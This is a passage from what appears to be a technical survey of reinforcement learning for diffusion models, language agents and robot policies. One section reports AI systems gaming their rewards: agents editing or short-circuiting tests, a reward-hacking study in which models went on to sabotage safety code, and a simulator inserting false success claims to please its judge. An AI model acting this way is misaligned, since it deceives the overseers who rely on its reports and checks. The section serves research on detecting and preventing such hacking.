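Training on several rewards can make it less rewarding to exploit a flaw in one of them. Suppose a second reward model gives every answer a 1. The average reward is then 6.5 for answers that exploit the flaw and 1 for all others. At β = 1, the optimal policy exploits the flaw 2.4% of the time instead of 86%. A second reward model that scored those answers lower than the others would reduce the rate further.

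Liang and colleagues saw this benefit in images. When they trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding a human-preference reward brought back richer scenes. This delayed hacking and made it less severe, but the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training.

Combining rewards slows progress on the main one. With three rewards, their method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 0.92, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. He et al. likewise found that a model trained on a mixture of 80% text legibility and 20% other rewards learned to draw text much more slowly than one trained with GARDO.

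### Soft-value methods

SQDF combines a pathwise gradient with a KL penalty at each denoising step. It estimates soft values by scoring a predicted image. The denoiser's early predictions are blurry, so SQDF instead uses a consistency model, a network trained to map a noisy array to a clean image in one step. It gives less weight to early steps, where the estimates are worst, and reuses old high-reward images to keep the outputs varied.

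Kang and colleagues also added KL penalties of different strengths to DDPO and DRaFT. SQDF mostly achieved better combinations of aesthetic score, prompt agreement and diversity than either, so its advantage doesn't come only from having a penalty. Giving early steps full weight eventually produced a higher aesthetic score but much worse prompt agreement and diversity. Removing the store of old images raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and slightly lowered diversity.

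SQDF aims to approximate the KL-penalised optimum more closely, but it doesn't correct the reward. For the rare flaw at β = 1, 86% of that optimum is worthless. Methods like this help when the damage comes from poor optimisation, such as noisy gradients or lost diversity.

### Early stopping

Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping, even with several rewards. It would have prevented the story writer's rating from falling from 803 to 501. But to see when quality peaks, the trainer needs a measure that doesn't share the proxy's mistakes, and has to check it often. In the rare-flaw example, the share of worthless answers rises from 2.4% to 13% to 86% as β falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1, so a trainer who checks only at β = 2 and β = 1 wouldn't notice the problem until most answers were worthless.

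Because the dynamics are known, developers can also check the reward before training begins. They can run a much stronger search than they plan to use, without risking damage to a robot, and read the highest-scoring outputs. The rare flaw would appear in a set of 100 ordinary samples only 1% of the time. The highest-scoring of 30,000 samples would reveal it 95% of the time, and a person would have to read only that one.

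## Where the dynamics stop being known

The transition rule for text is exact as long as the model writes all of the text. Once a user replies, or a computer runs a command the model wrote, the next state includes outside text that the rule for appending tokens can't supply. The planning description then covers only part of the process. How much it covers, and how easily a trainer can repeat the rest, depends on the task.

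| Task | Transitions the trainer can compute | Transitions from outside | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a person | Each token of a reply | The person's next message | The text can go back, but the person remembers |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Each token of a command | The command's output and its effects on files | Yes, by restoring a snapshot of the machine |
| Agent on live websites | Each token of a click or form entry | The next page and changes on the site's server | Rarely, since an order or a sent message stays |
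| Robot with a diffusion policy | Each denoising step | The motion of the robot and nearby objects | Someone must put everything back by hand |

The coding agent is closest to the case of known dynamics. A program usually gives the same output each time if the clock, the network and any random numbers are fixed, so a sandbox can serve as a simulator with resets. The main drawback is time. If an agent runs 20 commands of 30 seconds each, one run takes ten minutes. Measuring each command's credit with nine continuations, as VinePPO does for reasoning steps, would take almost 16 hours of machine time.

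When a model acts on a computer, the text so far is no longer a complete state, so a reset has to restore both the text and the machine. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer but may print nothing. If a trainer cuts the transcript back to before the deletion but doesn't restore the disk, the next command can fail for a reason that isn't in the text.

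Policy gradients still work in all four tasks, since they don't use the transition probabilities. The trainer only has to leave the environment's text out of the sum over tokens. The difficulty of collecting episodes changes, and so does what other methods can do.

### What the environment brings back

An agent may again have to explore to learn the dynamics. Suppose a user wants one of two itineraries, with equal probability. The right one earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Answering immediately earns 0.5 on average, while asking first earns 0.9. Without the user's reply, searching over possible answers cannot raise the average above 0.5. For a mathematics problem, by contrast, more computation can in principle replace any missing information.

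The environment also has random outcomes again. The agent can't change their probabilities, so the tilted distribution over whole episodes is no longer the optimum, as in the coin-flip example.

Some actions can't be undone, so an agent can't search over them by trying each one and keeping the best. Best-of-16 sampling is harmless for an essay, but an agent that tried 16 ways of buying a ticket might buy 16 tickets. It can still write and compare 16 plans within a turn, before it does anything that changes the world outside the text.

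### Tokens inside utterances

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) splits the decision process at this boundary. At the upper level, the state is the interaction so far and an action is a whole utterance, such as a question or a search command. The environment's response determines the next state. At the lower level, an action is one token, and the state also includes the tokens written so far in the current utterance. The lower-level episode ends when the utterance does, and its reward is the upper-level value of that utterance.

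Only the upper level needs the environment. ArCHer trains a critic there on stored episodes, using

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

where a is an utterance, s′ is the state after the environment has responded, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. V(s) is the average of Q over utterances that the current model might write in s. To train the lower level, the algorithm returns to a stored state, has the model write a new utterance, and raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to Q(s, a) − V(s). No user or website has to respond to the new utterance.

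In one experiment, a model had to identify a hidden word from a list of 157 by asking up to twenty questions, and lost a point for each step before the correct guess. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a version of GPT-2 tuned with ArCHer outperformed several prompting methods for the much stronger GPT-3.5. On the simplest task, a text-based detective game, ArCHer only matched the best earlier method.

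The hundredfold saving comes partly from the known token dynamics and partly from ArCHer's reuse of old episodes, which PPO discards. ArCHer's training became unstable when it stored only the 48 most recent episodes. In the word game, a small language model answered the questions, so the experiment didn't test the algorithm with the slow and expensive human replies that motivated it.

The lower level has exact transitions but a learned reward, so training can exploit errors in the critic. Valuing whole utterances helps limit those errors. Zhou and colleagues prove worst-case bounds on the error in estimated advantages, and the bound for a token-level critic is γ√L times the bound for an utterance-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. For L = 64 and γ = 0.95, the factor is 7.6.

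### Denoising steps inside robot steps

Robot control is a second example of the two-level process. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and denoises it into a short sequence of movements, based on the robot's sensor readings. The robot carries out the movements, and the policy then starts again from fresh noise with new sensor readings.

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) places the denoising process inside the robot's decision process. Here s_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a_t^k is the robot's planned movements with k denoising steps still to go. Within a robot step, the state is (s_t, a_t^{k+1}), the action is a_t^k, and the next state is (s_t, a_t^k). The robot moves only when k reaches 0, and the environment then determines s_{t+1}. An episode with 50 robot steps of 20 denoising steps each contains 1,000 decisions,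 but the environment determines only 50 of the transitions.

Their algorithm, DPPO, applies PPO to the combined process. Each denoising step has an exact log-probability, as in image generation. The value network takes only s_t as input, and all the denoising steps that produce one set of movements share the same advantage, multiplied by a factor that is smaller for noisier steps. Training only the last denoising steps, such as the last 10 of 20, was often enough.

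On Transport, a difficult simulated task for two robot arms, DPPO succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ren and colleagues knew of no earlier reinforcement learning algorithm that had reached 50%. They then trained policies in simulation to attach a table leg and ran them on a real robot without further training. DPPO's policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on the robot. A simpler policy, which adds noise only to the final movements, succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but failed every trial on the robot. When trained with a penalty for departing from human demonstrations, the simpler policy succeeded 53% of the time in simulation and 50% on the robot.

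The simpler policy moved jerkily on the robot. Its failure resembles the exploitation of a learned dynamics model, although engineers built this simulator rather than training it. DPPO's denoising steps seem to have kept exploration close to the demonstrations, where the simulator may also have been more accurate. Knowing the denoising dynamics added no knowledge of the table leg's physics. The 20 trials also covered only one task, so they are limited evidence about robots in general.

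### Credit within the denoising steps

DPPO credits a denoising step according to its position rather than what happened in it. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a value network for partly denoised movements. The network predicts the average value of the finished movements that could still follow, and the change in its prediction across a step is that step's credit. *DIA* rescales this credit and adds it to the ordinary advantage from the robot's decision process.

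| Simulated task | Measure | DPPO | DIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Success rate | 90% | 91% |
| Transport | Total reward | 356 | 439 |
| Lamp assembly | Success rate | 35% | 47% |
| Kitchen, every demonstration complete | Subtasks done, out of 4 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Kitchen, 17 of 551 demonstrations complete | Subtasks done, out of 4 | 3.30 | 3.79 |
| Kitchen, no demonstration complete | Subtasks done, out of 4 | 3.00 | 3.71 |

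On Transport, the higher reward comes from finishing sooner, since the median completion time fell by 21%. In the last row, DIA completed all four subtasks in 69% of episodes, while DPPO never did. The demonstrations contained the pieces of the task but no complete run, so training had to combine them in a new sequence. All these results come from simulation, and DIA needs many fresh episodes, which would be expensive to collect on a physical robot.

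Keeping the two levels separate was important. When Sohal and colleagues treated all the denoising and robot steps as one long chain, the best training reward on Transport was 235, compared with 318 for DPPO and 375 for DIA. The value network there has to predict how a half-denoised movement will turn out, how the environment will respond, and how fresh noise in every later robot step will affect the result. The effect of that later noise outweighs the effect of the current denoising step.

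Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, object that even the two-level process has too many decisions. Their method, NCDPO, draws all the denoising noise for a robot step in advance and treats it as part of the state. The movements are then an ordinary function f_θ of the state and the noise. NCDPO adds a little more noise, with standard deviation σ, to get the executed movements a. The gradient of their log-probability is

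( ∂f_θ/∂θ )ᵀ (a − f_θ) / σ²

with σ held fixed. The derivative of f_θ runs back through all the denoising steps, as in DRaFT. PPO multiplies this gradient by an advantage that it estimates from episodes, so it never needs a derivative of the environment. The method thus uses a pathwise gradient where the dynamics are known and a score-function gradient where they aren't.

NCDPO learned about as efficiently as PPO with a simple network when trained from scratch on two simulated walking and running tasks, while DPPO learned more slowly. In fine-tuning pretrained policies, NCDPO beat DPPO on simulated walking and running tasks but performed about as well as DPPO on robot-arm tasks.

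### Learned simulators for language agents

A trainer can also replace the environment with a learned model of it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "text world model" for a system that takes a state and an action and predicts the resulting web page, terminal output or user reply. For example, *WebWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict a browser's next state from the instruction and the history of pages and actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such simulators as stand-ins for environments whose rules are unknown or too complex.

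A learned simulator makes resets easy again, because its state is mostly text. It also lets an agent practise actions that would be irreversible in reality. But the trainer can now query the simulator's dynamics, not the real environment's, so the problems of planning in a learned model return.

Accuracy varies widely between environments. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in structured text games. Web pages are much longer, and a click usually changes only a small part, so some simulators predict just the change. Other simulators are programs written by a language model. These programs apply their rules consistently, but the rules may be wrong.

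Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a simulator of seven environments, including terminals, search engines and phone apps, on more than 10 million recorded interactions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), they tested it on 2,170 steps for which they had the real response. A separate language model rated each prediction against that response for accuracy, consistency and other qualities. The best simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, just above GPT-5.4, which averaged 58.3 without special training for the task. The simulator scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search, where the right response depends on what is on the web at that moment.

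Despite these errors, the simulator was useful for training. An agent trained with simulated search results scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The researchers had instructed the simulator to make the task harder, for instance by returning partial results so that the agent had to search again. Simulation without such instructions helped much less, so the advantage came from control over the training problems rather than from an accurate copy of the web.

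The researchers also trained agents in worlds with invented but consistent facts, and the agents' search skills carried over to real tasks. This keeps an agent from learning false facts about the real world from the simulator, but it doesn't correct errors in how the simulated environment behaves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training became less effective when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state, such as which files and programs were on the computer.

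Simulated users have a similar weakness. If a simulated customer always answers questions patiently, an agent may learn to ask ten questions, while real customers may leave after the third. More training against the simulator can't reveal this mistake, so the trainer needs some conversations with real people, even if most of the practice is simulated.

### When the agent can change its reward

With known dynamics, reward hacking exploits errors in the proxy reward, and the model cannot change how the reward is computed. An agent in an environment can sometimes change that computation. If the tests for a program are on the same computer as the agent, it can edit them, make the test program stop early and report success, or look up the expected answers, even if the tests were good to begin with.

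This is most likely to matter on hard tasks. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 passes because the agent tampered with the tests, and 10% of attempts solve the task honestly. As β approaches zero, the KL-penalised optimum in a deterministic sandbox keeps the relative probabilities of all passing attempts, so 0.1% of passing attempts involve tampering. If only one attempt in a million solves the task honestly, the same rate of tampering accounts for 99% of passing attempts. The problem is worse still when a mistake in the tests makes a task impossible, because only tampering then earns a reward.

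In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of this problem, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats but not in agent tasks.

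Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last didn't stop the cheating, but it largely kept the bad behavior from spreading to other situations. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often a model would discover it on its own.

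*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a later case in which a language model judge, rather than a test program, scored the simulator's predictions during training. The simulator learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised the score without making the predictions more accurate. An agent trained in such a simulator could receive false reports of success.

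The researchers added rule-based checks, required exact matches wherever the real output was predictable, and showed the judge only the marked prediction. For coding agents, a trainer can copy the finished program to a clean machine and run the tests there, where the agent can't change them. The reward then depends only on the submitted program, as long as that program can't interfere with the tests while they run. A wrong program may still pass if the tests are weak.

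### Two sets of probabilities for the same tokens

Even without an environment, a trainer may not know the policy's probabilities exactly, because the software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and the two programs add the terms in different orders.

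The number format affects the size of these errors. Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16 it is about 1.001, but the range is much smaller. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They then trained a model on 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training software, and then collapsed. With FP16, training reached almost 100%.

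Mixture-of-experts models have another problem. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of software on the same answers from a 30-billion-parameter model. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

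*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch on training. It introduces VeXact, generation software whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. For a mixture-of-experts model trained with standard software, the reward on a mathematics competition rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. For the same kind of model trained with VeXact, the reward reached 0.534.

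The researchers also checked, early in the training of a smaller model, whether each update moved the generated tokens' probabilities in the direction indicated by their advantages. The probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved the wrong way with standard software, and none did with VeXact. An update can improve the probabilities in the training software without improving them equally in the software that generates the answers.

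The usual correction multiplies each token's gradient by k = p/q, where p is the token's probability in the training software and q its probability in the generation software. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write this ratio as

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two log-odds. For ε = 1, k is 1.86 when p = 0.5 but only 1.02 when p = 0.99. They found that the size of ε hardly depends on how confident the model is. A fixed cap on k therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens, even if the two programs disagree just as much about confident ones.

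Using the exact ratio removes the bias in each token's probability, but a few tokens with enormous ratios can make the gradient very noisy. On a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues measured an average of about 7 for e^ε and 9.2 million for its square. They instead limit k to 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, which applies the same limit to ε at every confidence level. Of the corrections they compared on three mixture-of-experts models, this one had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks.

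| Fix | Measured effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | Mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller | Very large numbers can overflow |
| Reusing the recorded choice of experts | KL divergence between the programs halved, from 0.0015 to 0.00075 | Training 3.45% slower |
| Identical calculations in both programs | No mismatch | Some loss of generation speed |
| Capped reweighting | More stable training | Some bias remains, and the programs still disagree |

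Reusing the recorded experts brought the divergence close to the 0.00064 that Ma and colleagues measured for a model without experts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this reuse the most important change for stable training that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes it from reusing the experts that the training software chose before a round of updates. The latter method keeps the experts fixed while the weights change, but it doesn't make them match the experts used to generate the answer.

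Qi and colleagues point out that reweighting also leaves a mismatch at deployment, because it corrects the gradient for the policy in the training software, while users receive answers from the generation software. In their experiments, BF16 training with the best stable correction scored 34% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 39% for FP16 training. Part of that gap may come from slower learning, since corrections over whole answers are noisy.
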